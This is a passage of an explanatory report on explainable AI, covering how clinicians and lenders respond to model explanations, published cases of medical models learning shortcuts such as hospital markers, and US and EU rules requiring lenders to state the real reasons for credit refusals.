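Explanations may at least make clinicians less sure of a wrong answer. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians tried to recognise genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the AI was wrong, their confidence fell by an average of 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without. When it was right, their confidence rose by an average of 0.409 with explanations and 0.296 without. The uncertainty around these averages was large.

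Experience only partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists a wrong AI suggestion on 12 of 40 mammograms. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

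*Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) found that a classifier's heat maps changed when it moved between hospitals but did not show which of its predictions were wrong. The relationship between a map's plausibility and the prediction's correctness depended on the hospital, and for one type of network it reversed. A radiologist who had learned to trust plausible maps at one hospital could therefore be misled by them at another.

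The same study points out a limit of *class activation maps*, the family to which Jabbour's heat maps belong. Many image networks finish by averaging the strength of each pattern over the whole image and adding up the averages with weights. If aₖ(p) is the strength of pattern k at position p, wₖ is its weight and there are N positions, then, leaving out any constant,

score = Σₖ wₖ · (1/N) Σₚ aₖ(p) = (1/N) Σₚ [ Σₖ wₖ · aₖ(p) ]

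The expression in square brackets is the class activation map at position p, so the score is the average of the map. A doctor can't use a bright map to confirm a high score, because both come from the same calculation. The doctor can learn something new from the map's layout, but the results from different hospitals show how hard the layout is to interpret.

### Loan officers and judges

In a field experiment on lending, Wang, Zhang and Lu (*The Power of Disagreement*, 2025) found that loan officers were better at correcting an algorithm when they could see the main factors behind its recommendations. In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu says that seeing the factors did not make the officers disagree much more often, but made their disagreements more selective and more often right. They rejected fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more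 bad ones. The algorithm was already very accurate, so the gains came from a small number of cases. Officers who disagreed too much made worse decisions.

The useful warning was "self-contradiction", Lu's term for factors that did not fit together or did not fit the case. In an invented example, an algorithm might recommend refusing an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean payment record as its main factors. An officer can see that something is wrong without knowing whether each factor is a proper reason. That may be why explanations worked better here than in Jabbour's study, where a high pneumonia score and a bright patch on the bones did not obviously conflict. The loan study therefore provides little evidence about cues that are odd but consistent.

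Professionals may also avoid explanations, if they behave like the participants who played lenders in *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026). These participants were more likely to override a profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers. But when their bonuses depended on repayment, they asked for the AI's predictions and avoided the explanations. They avoided explanations less when these were framed as purely financial, which suggests that some people avoid explanations because they suspect a troubling reason.

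There is less direct evidence about judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that laboratory studies give participants only information relevant to risk, so they cannot show how anyone reacts to an odd cue. Studies of real bail decisions, however, give a reason to doubt judges' sense of what is relevant. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk of crime almost as often as those with a 48% risk. A model trained to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than they did, which suggests that judges give too much weight to striking details of individual cases.

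### Why ratings and decisions differ

Experts reject odd reasons when they rate models, but often fail to take them into account when they decide cases. This is partly because the materials differ. Han's doctors saw hand-drawn maps that were clearly right or clearly wrong, whereas real heat maps are often vague even when the model is sound. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven radiologists complained that a model's maps were too broad and missed their targets. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. A clinician who is used to such maps may take a highlighted collarbone for ordinary imprecision.

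The task also affects how much attention people give an explanation. Someone asked to recommend a model has little else to consider, while someone diagnosing a patient has symptoms, test results and an X-ray to consider as well. Clinicians may not look at the explanation if they agree with the prediction. One clinician interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, expected to open the explanation only when the AI's estimate of risk differed from their own.

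Clinicians who open an explanation only when they disagree with the model save time, but they miss some errors that the explanation could have revealed. Suppose that a biased model gets 1,000 yes-or-no diagnoses wrong, and that a clinician alone would get 73% of them right. In the other 270 cases, the clinician's first impression matches the model's wrong answer, so the clinician has no reason to open the explanation, even though nothing else would warn of the error.

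Experts' stated opinions of AI are also a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Gaube and colleagues in which clinicians said they were sceptical of AI advice but followed it anyway. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found that more experienced clinicians tended to trust AI less, which is reasonable because they usually need it less. But clinicians often could not tell which recommendations were wrong.

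A doctor's general distrust of a model therefore does not protect a patient from one of its errors. The doctors in Han's study could reject a model by choosing an option on a form. The clinicians in Jabbour's study would have had to recognise the fault from a single patient's heat map, decide that it made the score unreliable, and reach a better diagnosis themselves.

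## Case reports: when an odd cue was a fault and when it was a discovery

Jabbour and colleagues planted the biases in their models, so they knew which cues were faults. Developers usually have to work this out, and some published cases describe how they did it. We can't use these cases to estimate how often odd cues are faults, because researchers write up dramatic failures and surprising successes but rarely write up odd cues that turned out not to matter.

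### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another program produced readable rules. One of them, according to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), gave patients with a history of asthma a lower risk of death, although doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia.

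Asthmatics with pneumonia really did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which worked very well. According to Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, asthmatics probably also noticed trouble with their breathing sooner and sought help faster.

Whether the rule is a fault depends on its use. Suppose that 11% of all pneumonia patients die, and that 6% of asthmatics die with intensive care but 25% would die without it. A model trained on the records learns the 6% figure, which, as Caruana points out, is what an insurer needs to forecast its costs. A doctor deciding whom to send home needs the 25% figure, which the records don't contain because doctors rarely sent asthmatics home. Asthma is a stable proxy for the insurer's purposes, but a doctor who followed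 the model would remove the care that kept asthmatics' death rate low. A test on another hospital's records would probably not have exposed this problem, because doctors there would also have rushed asthmatics into intensive care.

The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they rejected them because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate. On one set of records its AUC was 0.77, against 0.86 for a neural network. AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

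Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate readable model on the records of 14,199 patients from the project. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the predicted chance of death, g is a fixed function that converts it into a score, and β₀ is a constant. Each fⱼ is a curve showing how one cue raises or lowers the score, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of cues. A doctor can inspect each curve separately. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression on the same records.

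The newer model's curves again showed asthma lowering the risk, and they showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier and more aggressive care, and they wanted to investigate before changing the model. The old rule-learning program had not found the chest pain rule, so correcting only the asthma rule would have left at least one similar problem in place.

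Caruana advises against deleting such cues from the data before training. A model without the asthma column could presumably learn part of the same pattern from related entries, such as wheezing. Keeping the column and editing its curve after training avoids this.

### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The warning came from this drop in performance rather than from a readable rule.

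The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as showing pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH. A program could therefore do well just by recognising the hospital. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the X-rays with pneumonia, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of those without. If a program ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image and treats images from the same hospital as ties, then

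AUC = (0.915 + 0.799) / 2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images. They also trained another network to identify the hospital, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from each of the two hospitals.

To find out whether a network would exploit the difference, they built five training sets of the same size, each with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. Only the split between the hospitals varied:

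| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| **5% / 5%** | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| **9% / 1%** | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| **9.9% / 0.1%** | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| **1% / 9%** | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| **0.1% / 9.9%** | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly an X-ray's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from the hospitals it was trained on, but its scores on X-rays from Indiana did not improve. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia.

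The original network's score fell from 0.931 at the two hospitals where it was trained to 0.815 in Indiana. Networks trained at only one of those hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so the original did at least as well there. Its 0.931 was inflated, but it may still have been the best of the three at finding pneumonia.

Heat maps helped only a little. They highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. But in a sample of NIH images, any one of about 36 of the 49 regions in each image was enough to identify the hospital with 95% certainty, so covering the token would not have hidden which hospital the image came from. Another network separated images taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken in its wards without a single mistake. By looking through the images themselves, the researchers found the likely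 reason, which was that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours.

### COVID-19 and the marker in the corner

Early in the pandemic, many developers trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the diagnosis. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such models, training one set on a collection like those in the published work and another on a collection whose images all came from the same region of Spain. Both sets had an average AUC above 0.99 on new images from their own collection, but the averages fell to 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other collection.

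Saliency maps highlighted the lungs in some images, but also side markers, arrows and image corners. To check, DeGrave and colleagues put the side marker from a positive X-ray into a negative one. They report that the model's output rose from −13.86 to −0.01 in log odds, or from a probability of about one in a million to about 50%. Only about four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. The opposite swap lowered a positive image's probability only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so the model was also using something else.

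Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex from chest X-rays at new hospitals as well as at those that supplied the training data. If COVID-19 were more common among men in both places, a detector could score well in both partly by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

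Better data can remove some of these cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) tested four COVID-19 collections and found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in the one assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three curated by medical professionals. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* reports that DeGrave and Janizek recommend having every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases.

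Newer work makes such alterations more systematic. *RoentMod* (2026) adds signs of one disease to normal X-rays and checks how a model's scores for other diseases change. Existing models also raised their scores for diseases that nobody had added. This may be reasonable when two diseases often occur together, just as snow was a reasonable clue to a wolf, but it means the score for one disease partly reflects signs of another.

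*Mask of Truth* (2025) covers parts of an image instead. It found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays. For glaucoma, an eye disease, the accuracy scores showed no sign of a shortcut, but the model could still be using the wrong property of the right part of the eye.

### Knees and beer

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) chose an absurd outcome rather than an absurd cue, training models to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports surprisingly accurate results. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* (2026) calls the accuracy for beans moderate and the accompanying saliency maps spurious.

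These models were suspect even without an explanation or a test at a new hospital, because knees don't show what people eat. The researchers traced the predictions to factors such as differences between clinics and X-ray machines. People who live near one clinic may well eat differently from those who live near another, so the correlation could be real but have nothing to do with knees.

Removing these cues hardly helped. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the researchers stopped a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before. So even if a model keeps most of its accuracy after losing a suspicious cue, its remaining cues may still not be medical.

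The experiment also suggests a check for anyone who thinks a model has found a new sign of disease in an X-ray. They can train the same kind of model on the same images to predict something the body part cannot show. If this second model succeeds, the first model's success at predicting the disease is weak evidence of a new sign.

### Connective tissue around breast tumours

Pathologists grade breast cancers using a scheme from the 1920s, based on whether the cancer cells form tubes, how abnormal their nuclei are and how many are dividing. For *Systematic Analysis of Breast Cancer Morphology Uncovers Stromal Features Associated with Survival* (2011), Beck, Sangoi and colleagues had a program measure 6,642 features instead of these three, many of them in the *stroma*, the connective tissue around the cancer cells. They trained a model on images from 248 Dutch patients to predict who would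 survive for five years. Eleven features contributed reliably to the predictions, and three of those were in the stroma.

They then tested the model on 286 patients in Vancouver, who included more older women and more cases of advanced cancer. A version that used only the three stromal features predicted survival there (p = 0.004), as did a version that used only the eight cancer-cell features (p = 0.02). Beck and colleagues call the stromal version stronger, but comparing p-values can't establish that. The full model still added information after they adjusted for age, tumour size, grade and other known factors, though the evidence was marginal. Its hazard ratio, which measures how the death rate rises with the score, was 1.54 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 2.32), where 1 means no association.

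Two of the three stromal features made biological sense once the researchers looked at the images. Patients did better when the stroma lay in large blocks apart from the cancer cells, as it does in a normal breast. They did worse when it contained dark spots such as the nuclei of inflammatory cells, and earlier research had linked inflammation to poor outcomes. The third feature measures how much elongated nuclei border round ones, and nobody knew why it should matter.

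The result was also less robust than its success in a second city suggests. The program has to distinguish stroma from cancer cells before it can measure the stroma, and the researchers had trained it to do this on images from both hospitals. When they used only the Dutch images for this step, the model no longer significantly predicted survival in Vancouver. Even the version trained on images from both hospitals gave two samples from the same patient the same risk rating, high or low, in only 69% of 190 patients.

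### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for ideas that it uses and people do not. They represented each idea as a vector *v*, a direction in the space of the network's internal numbers, and found it by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to the conditions that define the idea

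where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the vector's entries. Keeping this sum small sets many entries to zero, which strips out irrelevant information. The researchers kept only ideas that contained information missing from human games and that they could teach to another AI system with no prior knowledge of them.

They then chose chess positions to illustrate the ideas and gave them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. In one position, most players would capture with a rook and continue on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to begin regrouping its pieces on the other side.

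In a study by Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), all four grandmasters became better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying its solutions. The researchers call the study preliminary and present it as a proof of concept. It tested only four players and compared their scores before and after, so practice may explain some of the gain.

The scores measure agreement with AlphaZero, which is a reasonable standard only because AlphaZero plays better than the grandmasters. People can check a strange chess move by playing on from it, and Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because the truth is much easier to establish there than in medicine.

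### Signals that people could not see

People can also learn from a model that recognises sex in retinal photographs, a task at which ophthalmologists ordinarily do no better than chance. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023, *PNAS Nexus*) used a network trained on this task to work out how male and female retinas differ. They then taught ophthalmologists to recognise the differences, and the doctors went on to perform significantly better than chance. Models can also identify race from X-rays, which radiologists cannot do.

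The same signal can be a discovery in one model and a fault in another. Recognising a patient's sex from a chest X-ray is correct if the model was asked to identify it. In a COVID-19 detector, sex can act as a shortcut that people cannot see when the detector is in use.

### How the tests compare

Each of the tests in these cases can give a misleading result:

| Test | Case where it helped | How it can mislead |
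|---|---|---|
| **Trying new sites** | Pneumonia X-rays | A cue may work everywhere for a reason that makes it useless |
| **Removing the cue** | None of these cases on its own | The model may switch to a substitute, as with the knees |
| **Altering the cue in the input** | COVID-19 side markers | It shows what the model uses, not what affects the patient |
| **Finding a mechanism** | Asthma | People can invent a convincing mechanism for a false pattern |

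Zech and colleagues give another example of a cue that could pass testing at every new site. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so a model may learn to detect the tube. It would score well on X-rays from any hospital but could miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and have no tube yet. Someone therefore has to check what the X-ray will show when the doctor needs the diagnosis.

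Swapping a marker in an image proves that the model relies on it, but doesn't test whether the marker causes infection. People reject the marker because they already know that it cannot. To find out directly whether asthma protects people with pneumonia, researchers would have to withhold intensive care from some asthmatics. Caruana and colleagues note that such experiments are usually unethical, so developers have to learn from records in which patients' outcomes reflect both their underlying risk and the care they received.

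That depends heavily on experts' knowledge of mechanisms. In the asthma case the doctors' explanation was probably right, but by Caruana's account they saw the rule first and then suggested that intensive care had probably produced it. The explanation involving inflammation in the stroma has firmer support, because researchers had linked such inflammation to breast cancer before the program found it.

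### From the model to the world

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that some outside evidence of this kind is always necessary. They describe the usual reasoning as a chain:

f ← h* ← g*

Here f is the real process, h* is a model that approximates it, and g* is an explanation that approximates the model. Scientists check that the model is reliable, meaning that its predictions match real outcomes, and that the explanation is faithful to the model. Neither check compares how the model works with how the real process works. Even with perfect reliability and faithfulness, the model could work differently from the real process.

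The asthma rule fits this argument well. Anyone could read the rule and see what it used, and it described the records correctly. The conclusion that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia would still have been false. Doctors supplied the missing information about how hospitals treat asthmatics.

Oh and Jin accept that an explanation can suggest how a process might work, but they still want support from existing theory, from similar systems that scientists already understand, or from experiments on the process itself. They do not settle how much support is enough, which is the hard part in a case like the third stromal feature.

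Reliabilist philosophers hold that a good record of prediction is enough for some purposes. Oh and Jin agree when the purpose is prediction. A hospital could use the border between elongated and round nuclei to estimate a patient's chances without knowing why this works, as long as it keeps checking that the estimates hold for its own patients. But a researcher hoping to treat breast cancer by changing the stroma would need evidence that changing it makes patients live longer.

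## Laws that require the real reason to be told

A lender can use a cue to predict who will repay without knowing why it works. But if a US lender refuses someone credit, it has to name the cue. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 introduced the *adverse action notice*, the statement of reasons a lender must give when it refuses credit or worsens its terms. Regulation B, which sets out the details, requires the notice to state the "principal reason(s)". A lender may not simply write that the applicant missed the qualifying score.

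Selbst and Barocas write that these notices are meant to alert people to the decision, teach them how they might get a different one, and discourage discrimination. A 1976 Senate report argued that lenders would stop discriminating only if they "know they must explain their decisions".

### The age of an automobile

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on Regulation B, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires a lender to disclose the actual reasons for a decision even if the applicant cannot see what they have to do with creditworthiness, as with "age of automobile". When a scoring system made the decision, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored, and must include every one that was a principal reason.

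The rule requires the stated reason to be faithful, whether or not it is plausible. If the real reason was the age of a car, a notice that says so is correct, even if the applicant finds it absurd. A lender that cites low income instead breaks the rule, however sensible that sounds. The rule would also exclude the kind of explanation that persuaded most of Lakkaraju and Bastani's law students, which named cues that the model did not use.

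Under the commentary, though, the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". In the credit-scoring system from 1980, newcomers scored higher than people who had lived at an address for two years. A notice citing "length of residence" would probably persuade a two-year resident not to move, although moving would have raised the score at once.

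The regulation sets no number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. Selbst and Barocas discuss an imaginary scoring system, devised by the legal scholar Winnie Taylor, that has eight factors. If an applicant falls one point short, a better score on any of the eight would have changed the result, so all eight could count as principal reasons and any choice of four is arbitrary.

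### Profession is not income

In September 2023 the CFPB explained how it would apply these rules to machine learning. Its Circular 2023-03 (Federal Register, 2024) concerned a sample form on which lenders can tick common reasons for refusal. According to Selbst and Barocas, most lenders keep to the reasons on this form because using it properly protects them legally.

Suppose an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession. The lender might tick the form's box for "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", arguing that profession affects future earnings. The CFPB thought that ticking this box, or writing "insufficient projected income", would probably break the law. The lender would have to name the profession. This matters because an applicant who reads "income" will look for payslips, and will not think to check whether the lender recorded the right job.

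The circular also covered reasons that are true but vague. If a lender cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop, it would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods, not just "purchasing history". The CFPB cited a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had limited customers' credit partly because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. The CFPB reasoned that because lenders do not have to explain why a factor matters, naming it precisely may be even more important when its connection to creditworthiness is not intuitive.

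An earlier document, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), says that lenders still owe applicants specific reasons for a refusal when an algorithm is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons. On that view, a lender could hardly base refusals on a signal people can't perceive, because nobody could describe it in a letter.

Lawyers writing for the industry objected to the 2023 circular. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) describes an "enormous difference in specificity" between the circular's examples and the CFPB's own form, which offers reasons as broad as "unable to verify income". The objection is somewhat persuasive against the shopping example, because the commentary itself accepts "length of residence". It is less persuasive against the profession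 example, because "income" is a different factor from profession, not a broader description of it.

### The US position since the withdrawal

On 12 May 2025, under new leadership, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau explained that it now wants to issue guidance only where doing so is necessary and reduces the burden on companies, that it is cutting back enforcement, and that it does not think anyone's reliance on the old guidance justifies keeping it. The bureau described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, from the law firm Morgan Lewis, still listed both as withdrawn in April 2026.

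CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) makes no specific criticism of either circular on adverse action notices. But it claims that the bureau's guidance often went beyond the statutes, and it criticises one of the withdrawn documents, on fees for account information, by name. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, therefore goes too far when it stresses in its summary that the notice does not question the content of any of the documents.

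The commentary, including the line about the age of an automobile, was still in place in August 2026. The CFPB had changed other parts of Regulation B in April, as NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes. The circulars had only stated how the bureau read the law and did not themselves bind lenders. Lenders therefore still have to give the actual reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how this applies to professions or shopping, and they face less risk that the bureau will act against them. State attorneys general and other federal regulators can still enforce parts of consumer finance law.

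### How a lender picks the principal reasons

When many factors contribute to a score, the lender has to decide which ones mattered most. The commentary describes two acceptable methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average in some group:

shortfall = (group's average points for the factor) − (applicant's points for the factor)

The group can be the applicants who only just passed, or all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. In this invented example, the pass mark is 180 and the applicant scored 142:

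| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Payment history** | 60 | 65 | 5 | 85 | 25 |
| **Income** | 45 | 50 | 5 | 60 | 15 |
| **Length of residence** | 27 | 37 | 10 | 34 | 7 |
| **Age of automobile** | 10 | 28 | 18 | 26 | 16 |
| **Total** | 142 | 180 | 38 | 205 | 63 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list "age of automobile" and "length of residence" under the first method, and "payment history" and "age of automobile" under the second. Both notices are accurate and acceptable, but the second sounds more sensible, so a lender that wants to avoid puzzling customers can choose the method that produces more familiar reasons.

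When a system simply adds up points, these shortfalls are already a feature attribution, because they divide the gap between the applicant and the group among the factors. A complex model has no separate points for each factor, so a lender has to estimate them. One widely used method calculates *Shapley values*, an idea from game theory. It starts with the data of a comparison applicant and swaps in the real applicant's details one at a time, recording how the score changes with each swap. Because the change can depend on which details are already in place, the method averages over every possible order:

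φₖ = average over all orders of [ v(S and k) − v(S) ]

Here S is the set of details swapped in before detail k, v is the model's score, and φₖ is the share of the difference assigned to k. The lender can then report the factors that lowered the score most.

Factors that work in combination make the result harder to interpret. Suppose a model takes off 40 points if an applicant has an old car and has also moved recently, but nothing for either alone. Whichever detail is added second accounts for all 40 points, so averaging over both orders assigns 20 to each. The notice would list both, but the applicant couldn't tell from it that changing either one would restore all 40 points. CFPB's *Innovation spotlight providing adverse action notices when using AI/ML models*, an archived blog post, acknowledged that such "complex interrelationships" raise questions about compliance, but said the existing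 rules are flexible, partly because lenders need not explain how or why a factor counted.

The commentary accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two it describes. Similarity is easy to check for a table of points but much harder for a neural network, which has no points to compare. The commentary requires a faithful list of reasons but sets no test of faithfulness, such as checking whether the score changes when the cited factors do.

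The reasons must also come from the stage or stages that led to the refusal. If the applicant passes the scoring stage and a loan officer then refuses the application, the notice must give the officer's reasons. If the score neither passes nor fails the applicant and the officer refuses after reviewing the case, the notice must give reasons from both the scoring and the review.

### The European right to understand and challenge

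The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) builds on a person's right to see their data. Under Article 15(1)(h), someone subject to certain automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". When the regulation was new, Selbst and Barocas contrasted this with the American notice, which identifies the facts that counted in one decision but not the rules that connected them to the outcome.

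The right is linked to Article 22, which restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. According to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the law firm Arthur Cox, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with the person. In such cases, a credit agency can't avoid Article 22 by arguing that it only supplies the score.

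The Court of Justice (CJEU) turned to the content of the explanation in February 2025, in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). As *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria even though CK's credit score was good. CK asked how the company had reached this result, and the dispute went through the Austrian data protection authority to a court in Vienna, which referred it to the CJEU.

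The court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation must enable her to "understand and challenge the automated decision", according to the court's press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far the result would have changed if her data had been different.

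Trade secrets do not cancel the right to an explanation, but Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* notes that the agency need not disclose the algorithm itself. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests in private.

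Like the American commentary, this ruling requires a faithful explanation, one that describes what the agency actually did. The person must also be able to understand it. The ruling doesn't require plausibility, since CK could fully understand a rule and still think it ridiculous.

The court's suggestion about different data would fill the main gap in the American notice. In the invented example, the applicant reads "age of automobile" and might buy a newer car. If the new car earned the 28 points typical of people who just passed, the total would rise from 142 to 160, still 20 points short of passing. An explanation that included this calculation would save the applicant the expense of the car.

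### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. It applies when an organisation uses the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then ask for a clear and meaningful account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, this one also covers decisions in which a human took part. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

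Article 86 covers systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, which Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms are high-risk. The annex also lists systems that price life and health insurance, but not car insurance, so Article 86 would not help the man in The Hague who paid more to insure his car because his house number included a letter.

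It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. In July 2026, an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the obligations for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* specifies that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in a later chapter, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Article 86 therefore seems to apply already. But the rule that determines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so a lender could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027.

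### What a person can do with a baffling reason

A true reason is most obviously useful when the data behind it are wrong. If a lender has recorded a four-year-old car as fourteen years old, an applicant given the reason "age of automobile" knows exactly what to check, whether or not the connection with repayment makes sense. The source of the data also matters. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that a lender must identify the company behind any consumer report that contributed to a refusal, but that an applicant's rights over a rental record depend on how the lender obtained it.

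Changing one's behaviour in response to a notice is less reliable. American lenders need not tell applicants which direction of change would help, and an odd cue may predict repayment without affecting it. Someone who borrows money to replace an old car may get a better score while becoming less able to repay. Publishing the reason could lead so many applicants to do this that a car's age would no longer predict repayment. Selbst and Barocas note that companies sometimes withhold details for fear of such manipulation.

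Challenging the decision is harder still if the data are correct. A US lender does not have to justify the factor in the notice, though whether it may use the factor at all is a separate legal question. An applicant who suspects discrimination sees only one decision and, as Selbst and Barocas point out, cannot tell from it how often the lender refuses other groups.

Some laws let people ask a human to reconsider a decision. A Colorado law signed in May 2026 takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). After an adverse decision on a serious matter such as a loan, people will be able to have factual errors corrected and ask for human review. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado enacts new law regulating automated decision making technology* explains that the reviewer must have the authority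 to change the decision, look at the main evidence, and not simply defer to the system. Companies only have to provide a review where this is commercially reasonable, and PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state has adopted rules on when a company may decline.

A reviewer could easily spot that the lender had the wrong car on file. Judging whether people with old cars miss more payments is much harder, and a single application contains no evidence about it. As in the experiment with biographies, a reviewer who dislikes the reason may overrule the system more often without making better predictions.

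Knowing the real reason can help even when there is nothing to correct, change or dispute. The man at number 83A could not reasonably have changed his address, and it did include the letter, but most Dutch insurers did not charge extra for that. If his insurer had blamed the risk of theft in his neighbourhood, he might have assumed that every company would charge him the same. Knowing about the letter gave him a good reason to ask other insurers for a price.

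## Rules on whether an odd but predictive cue may be used

An applicant can learn from a notice that the age of a car counted against them, but not whether the lender was allowed to consider it. Some rules let a company use almost any cue that predicts the outcome, apart from a short list of forbidden ones. Others also require a sensible link between the cue and the outcome, but not proof that the cue causes the outcome.

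### Credit

US credit law mostly allows lenders to use odd but predictive cues. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, part of the official commentary on Regulation B, a lender may generally consider "any information obtained" when it evaluates an application. The main exceptions are characteristics such as race, religion and sex.

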